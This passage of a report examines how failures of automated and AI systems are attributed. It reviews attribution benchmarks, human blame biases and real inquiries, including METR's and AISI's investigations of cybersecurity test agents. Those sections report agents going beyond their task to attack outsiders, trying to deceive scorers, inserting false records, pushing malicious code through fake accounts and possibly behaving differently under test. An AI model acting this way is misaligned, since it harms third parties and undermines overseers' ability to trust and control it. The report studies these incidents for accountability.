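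Strong general models do nearly as well on those 126 runs when someone simply shows them the log and asks for the decisive mistake. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 named the right step 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 between 45% and 50%, compared with 12% for random guessing. Long runs are harder. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 of them, with a median of 48 steps between the original error and the end. The best method tested found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and the responsible role in 51.1%.

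Much higher figures usually come from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* creates them by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that found the exact step in 90.9% of such runs, but in only 27.1% of runs from another collection, which had failed naturally. The program still scored 86.8% on the artificial failures when the researchers hid the content words, so the steps with inserted errors probably differ from ordinary steps in ways largely unrelated to the mistake. The council should ask any vendor advertising 90% accuracy whether the failures in its tests were artificial or natural.

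Better records make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 natural failures along with everything each agent had received. Their method found the right step 17% of the time with only the agents' outputs, 30% with the inputs and a description of the system added, and 33% when it also reran the system from suspicious steps. This is good evidence for logging the full request as well as the answer.

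Some of the remaining errors may not be errors, because experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The paper concludes that many failures have no single correct explanation. However, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much better agreement when three annotators each chose one critical step. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.67 on longer programming tasks. People may therefore find it easier to agree on the most important mistake than on a full list.

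*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 diagnoses of software failures by AI agents and found that even those naming the right component often gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread. Some tools are also consistently biased. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, weaker models too often attributed an agent's failure to a defect in the task it had been given. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be blaming the tenant's file for the language model's omission.

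One remedy is to let the tool leave a case open. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps a list of competing explanations, with the evidence for and against each. On 66 real incidents, it completed slightly fewer diagnoses than a version without the list (62 against 65), but its answers scored higher for quality (57.7 against 51.0).

These tests cover AI agents and computer systems, not caseworkers and supervisors, so a council could use such tools only for the automated part of its pipeline. Even there, the tools are better at narrowing the search to a few steps than at identifying the right one. Duan and colleagues' program ranked the right step first in 37% of the 126 Who&When runs and among its top three in 78%.

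### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Reviewers have their own habits in assigning blame. In experiments that Awad and colleagues reported in 2020, people judged fatal crashes of cars driven jointly by a human and a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. The benefits case also combines human and machine errors, which suggests that the caseworker could become a moral crumple zone.

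The bias can also run the other way. In experiments that Liu and Du published in 2022, also about cars under shared control, participants blamed the automation and its creators more than the human driver. Small differences in the scenario may therefore determine who gets blamed.

People also judge someone by whether they followed the machine's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to assess a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the system had recommended something unusual, rejecting it did not improve their judgement in the same way. A caseworker who expects the same reaction has a reason to accept recommendations he doubts.

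All these participants read short invented stories, and trained reviewers with full records may judge differently. A simple precaution is to write down what each link did, with the evidence, before anyone discusses whose fault it was.

### From contribution to duty and answerability

The rule for choosing the decisive step can already include a judgement about duty. Liao and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, which in the benefits case is the failure to update the address. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a missed check if a later link had the job of catching the mistake and could still have done so. Their rule would place the failure with the caseworker or the supervisor. Both rules can start from the same facts, so a reviewer should establish the contributions first and consider duties separately.

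For each contribution, the reviewer uses the procedures in force on 2 March to find out who had a duty to prevent it, then checks whether that person had the information, authority and time to fulfil that duty. The reviewer can decide who should explain what happened only after both steps. The table is based on the assumption that interviews and test claims confirmed the tight quota, the slow login and the missing procedure for address changes.

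| Contribution | Duty, and whether the person could fulfil it | Who should explain |
|---|---|---|
| The new address stayed in the case file | Post room staff followed their procedure. The service manager had a duty to provide one that worked | The service manager |
| The model scored the claim using old data | Depends on whether the contract required the vendor to refresh its addresses | The vendor, and whoever agreed the contract |
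| The summary omitted the letter | The manager who introduced the tool had a duty to test it for omissions, and could have done so | That manager |
| The caseworker accepted the recommendation | He had a duty to weigh the evidence, but little time to open the file | The caseworker, and whoever set the quota |
| The supervisor approved the batch | She had a duty to check it, but saw only 25 claim numbers | The supervisor, and whoever designed the screen |
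| The payment system stopped the money | Software has no duties. Its owner could have added a check for newer addresses | The system's owner |

Someone can also neglect a duty without contributing to the outcome. Suppose an auditor skipped the annual test of the scoring model, but the test used only current addresses and would have missed the fault that stopped the payment. The council should still deal with the skipped test, because the test might catch a different fault next year.

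A serious objection to this exercise is that dividing up responsibility makes it harder to learn. If a report gives the caseworker 30%, he has reason to argue it down to 10%, and his colleagues have reason to resist because the difference would fall on them. People then spend the interviews defending themselves. Percentages also hide how faults combine, as the old address and the incomplete summary did.

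The objection is right about percentages, which have no sound basis here, but it is much weaker against describing contributions. Unless the council knows whether the summary affected the caseworker's decision, it can't know whether better summaries would help. Instead of percentages, the report can describe each contribution as a possible repair, with its uncertainty: "If the summary had mentioned the letter, the caseworker would probably have continued the payment." This gives the manager something to fix and the caseworker less to dispute. If the council and the vendor later need percentages to split the cost of compensating the tenant, they can negotiate them under the contract, without using what staff said in their interviews.

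## What past investigations could and could not recover

The benefits case is invented, so the reviewer has every log they need. Real investigators have to work with what somebody happened to record and is willing to hand over. The available records varied widely across four cases between 2018 and 2026: a death during a road test of a self-driving car, a lawsuit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, an American missile strike on a school in Iran, and two inquiries into AI agents that attacked outsiders while taking cybersecurity tests. The questions for each case are which records existed, who wrote and held them, and what investigators could and could not determine from them.

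### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

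The most useful records came from Uber's own equipment in the car. The driving system had logged what its sensors detected and how it classified each object, and a camera had filmed the operator.

According to Fortune (2019), the radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. It then reclassified her several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. Meanwhile, as Bus & Motorcoach News reports, the interior video showed the operator looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone.

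These records established what the software had done and much of why. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so the next question was about the people who had designed it. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's claim is the same kind of evidence as the vendor's rerun of the tenant's score, and it is weaker than an independent test because Uber was describing its own system after its engineers knew what had gone wrong.

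The NTSB then looked beyond the car, much as an AcciMap analyst would. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had interior videos that could have revealed the problem before anyone died, but it rarely used them to check whether its operators were watching the road. It had also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

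Only the operator was prosecuted. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The outcome resembles a moral crumple zone, although the video is good evidence that she neglected a duty she could have fulfilled.

It is less clear what the operator was looking at. Police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu showing that a television programme was playing on her phone until about the time of the crash. Neither she nor Uber controlled these records. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the programme and had been checking work messages on another phone. A video of someone's face shows where they are looking but not what is on the screen, and no trial tested her account because she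 pleaded guilty.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a man in Florida was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

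Most of the reconstruction took place in a lawsuit, where each side looks for the records that help its case. Before the trial, Tesla relied on its warnings that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the system had detected the Tahoe but failed to warn the driver.

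Testing this last claim required a batch of data that Tesla called a *collision snapshot*. According to The Spokesman-Review, it shows exactly what the car's cameras detected before the crash. Tesla said it could not find the data.

The plaintiffs could also search the car's Autopilot computer, which the Florida Highway Patrol still had. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who specialised in recovering data from damaged Teslas. He warned them, according to ITC.ua, that switching the computer on could destroy evidence, so they worked under controlled conditions and he examined a copy of its memory. He found the data within minutes. Someone or something had marked it for deletion, but computers often keep deleted data until new data overwrites it. The Washington Post, quoted by FlowingData (2025), reported that he also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot within moments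 of the crash.

Tesla's software had written both the data on the computer and the snapshot that Tesla received, so neither was strictly an independent record. But a copy outside the company's control was enough to make up for the missing file. Luckily, the police had kept the hardware, so the data survived until the jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. The council, by comparison, might keep its logs for only 19 months.

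The recovered data settled part of the technical dispute. ITC.ua reports that Autopilot had registered the pedestrians just before the collision. According to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), the car had also correctly detected that it was heading off the drivable part of the road, but it gave no alert and its automatic emergency brakes did not activate.

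The recovered data could not show whether an alert would have made the driver look up in time, because nobody can rerun the event with an alert added. It also could not show why Tesla had failed to produce its own copy, because proof that a company received a file does not establish whether it later lost track of the file or concealed it. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that Tesla's lawyer called the data "an amazingly helpful piece of information".

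In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash and awarded about $43 million in compensation from the company, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors needed a percentage to divide the compensation between Tesla and the driver, but they could not get one from the crash data.

The verdict was still under appeal in July 2026. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites the electric-car site Electrek in reporting that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief with the federal appeals court on 9 July. The states asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Their main arguments concern the size of the award, not the recovered data.

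### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile struck a primary school in Minab, Iran. Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT. The lowest published figure for children killed is at least 123.

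The US government has not published its investigation. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. But most of what the public knows about the cause comes from what anonymous officials told journalists, often as summarised by other journalists.

These accounts describe a chain similar to the one in the benefits case, with an outdated record, a note that contradicted it, software that helped choose what to act on, and people who approved the result.

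The outdated record is the best-supported part. In March, a person familiar with the preliminary findings said that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used target coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. KEYT, citing CNN, reported that the military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

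The Decoder describes a Los Angeles Times report that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also mentions flaws in two databases that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees, and a delay in moving from one to the other. So a correction may have existed without reaching the people who needed it, as with the tenant's letter.

Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the platform's logs could be among the most important evidence, because they might show when each alert appeared, who saw it and what that person did next.

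AI's role is the most disputed part. The Maven Smart System is military software that helps analysts find potential targets. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Investigators were examining whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame.

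Other March reports blamed people. A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike. Some reports said outright that humans, not AI, were at fault.

Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon's unreleased review gave AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists four contributing factors from the same account: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and the headline claims more than this list supports.

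The March and September reports conflict less than their headlines suggest, because overreliance on AI is a human error. If software recommends a site based on an old entry and a person approves the recommendation without checking it, someone could truthfully call the strike a human error and also say that AI contributed to it. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not establish how much the software contributed.

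An outsider cannot establish several facts that would help to answer this:

- whether Maven brought the site to the planners' attention or repeated a target that was already on a list
- whether the note about the school, or any alert, appeared on the screen of someone who could have stopped the strike
- who approved the target, how long they spent on it and how many others they approved that day
- how often people rejected Maven's recommendations

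If the site had been on a target list for years, the military might have struck it without Maven. If Maven picked it out of thousands of places, its recommendation may have been decisive.

The Pentagon may already know the answers. When the formal investigation began, officials planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, KEYT reports. An official said the delay that followed was because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings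 from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the findings made public. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October.

Failures that go back years are a good reason for a long inquiry, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had put off reviewing the intelligence that the outdated entry apparently came from. The military has legitimate secrets about its sources and weapons, but it could leave these out of a published summary and still disclose whether Maven had recommended the site and what the people who approved it had seen.

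Until then, more press reports do not necessarily mean more evidence. Several may rely on the same few officials, and the summaries of Bloomberg's account all depend on Bloomberg.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents did this. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

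The investigators had two main sets of records: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Both came from OpenAI, which also chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

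The transcripts were particularly useful for studying motive. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 expressed interest in how the test was scored, while 89 were interested in solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scoring appeared to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. An investigator who knew only that the agents were taking a test might have assumed that they wanted to steal the answers.

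The reasoning text also showed that the agents thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts to look for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check. Without the reasoning text, it would have been hard to explain why agents that already had a passing answer kept looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, so ignorance of the limits does not explain why they joined.

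As with any reasoning trace, this evidence may not reflect what caused the action. METR could not test the stated motives by replay on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and METR had no access to it.

METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did this work, and it was also the model behind most of the remaining 5% of the agents. It made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data in an early draft, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that it had lied, but could not rule this out. The researchers did not have time to check the 100 classifications in detail.

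The investigators checked whether their records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, the dataset covered a little over 90% of the activity.

The comparison was possible only after METR asked for more data. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project. A fuller set showed that it was an agent's name.

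The integrity of the records was also in doubt. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had created as small experiments. By the time OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter the messages. METR thinks they probably did not, but cannot rule it out.

The inquiry could say much less about the people involved. METR's report gives this sequence:

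| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage |
| 5 July | OpenAI begins a security investigation |
| 6 July | OpenAI replaces the affected server, which erases the messages that earlier agents had left there |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of the experiments |
| 8 July | Agents begin exchanging messages again |

METR's report doesn't cover who approved the restart, what that person knew about the erased messages or whether anyone objected, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. Replacing the server was a reasonable security measure, but it destroyed evidence. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything it read dates from 7 July or later, and it saw only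 one transcript from before 6 July.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company investigated the human side of the incident by examining why existing safeguards had failed. The report says that the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, which is better than having no outside check, but OpenAI was still examining its own decisions.

METR's researchers also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have had less reason to worry.

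### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to investigate its own cybersecurity test from July 2026, in which some agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

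AISI held the transcripts, but some of the evidence was outside its control. GitHub, the software platform where the agent had approached the project, confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken the platform's rules. AISI therefore could not have changed the whole account without anyone noticing.

AISI's report is unusually direct about its own part in the incident. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the models' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, and it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. AISI says it failed to reconsider the risk quickly enough as models became more capable.

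In some runs, a badly configured prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The report attributes all these decisions to the institute as a whole, which makes AISI answerable but does not identify which role or procedure let the old judgement about risk stand.

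It was harder to establish whether Mythos 5 had understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI at first found the evidence mixed, then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

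*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) also describes replays in which researchers changed one thing by telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks. The rate should have fallen if the model had attacked only because it believed that nobody involved was real, so the result is good evidence against that explanation. However, the replays were themselves simulations, and the model may have doubted what it was told. They cannot establish what the model believed in the original run.

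Anthropic analysed the same incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, which agrees with AISI's total of ten once the single run with an OpenAI model is added. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test. Counting attacks in replays can't show which explanation is right, because either would lead to fewer attacks.

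Even the number of incidents investigators find depends on which records they search. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission while gathering records that METR, an outside organisation, had requested, and they found a fourth case. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

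### The cases compared

Only the NTSB inquiry combined an outside investigator, legal power to demand records, freedom to choose the questions and a published report. It is also the case in which the public learned most about the human decisions before the event.

| Inquiry | Main records | Who wrote and held them | What they settled | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Driving-system log; interior video; streaming records | Uber wrote the log and video; Hulu wrote and held the streaming records | How the car misjudged Herzberg; that the operator looked away; Uber's weak supervision | Which screen the operator was looking at |
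| Benavides v. Tesla | Collision snapshot; data on the Autopilot computer | Tesla's software wrote both; Tesla received the snapshot, and the police kept the computer | That the car detected people and gave no alert; that Tesla received the data | Whether an alert would have helped; why Tesla did not produce its copy |
| Minab | Target databases; alerts in the targeting platform; interviews | US military and intelligence agencies | In public, only a preliminary finding of US responsibility and reports of outdated data | How much Maven contributed; what the people who approved the strike saw |
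| METR on OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI's systems and the agents wrote them; OpenAI held and supplied them | The main sequence of events; the agents' stated motives | Whether the stated motives were the real causes; why OpenAI approved the restart |
| AISI on its own test | Transcripts of 122 runs; GitHub's records; replays | AISI held the transcripts and ran the replays; GitHub held its own records | What the agents did; AISI's own choices; that belief in a simulation is not the full explanation | What the model took to be real; why newer models behaved better |
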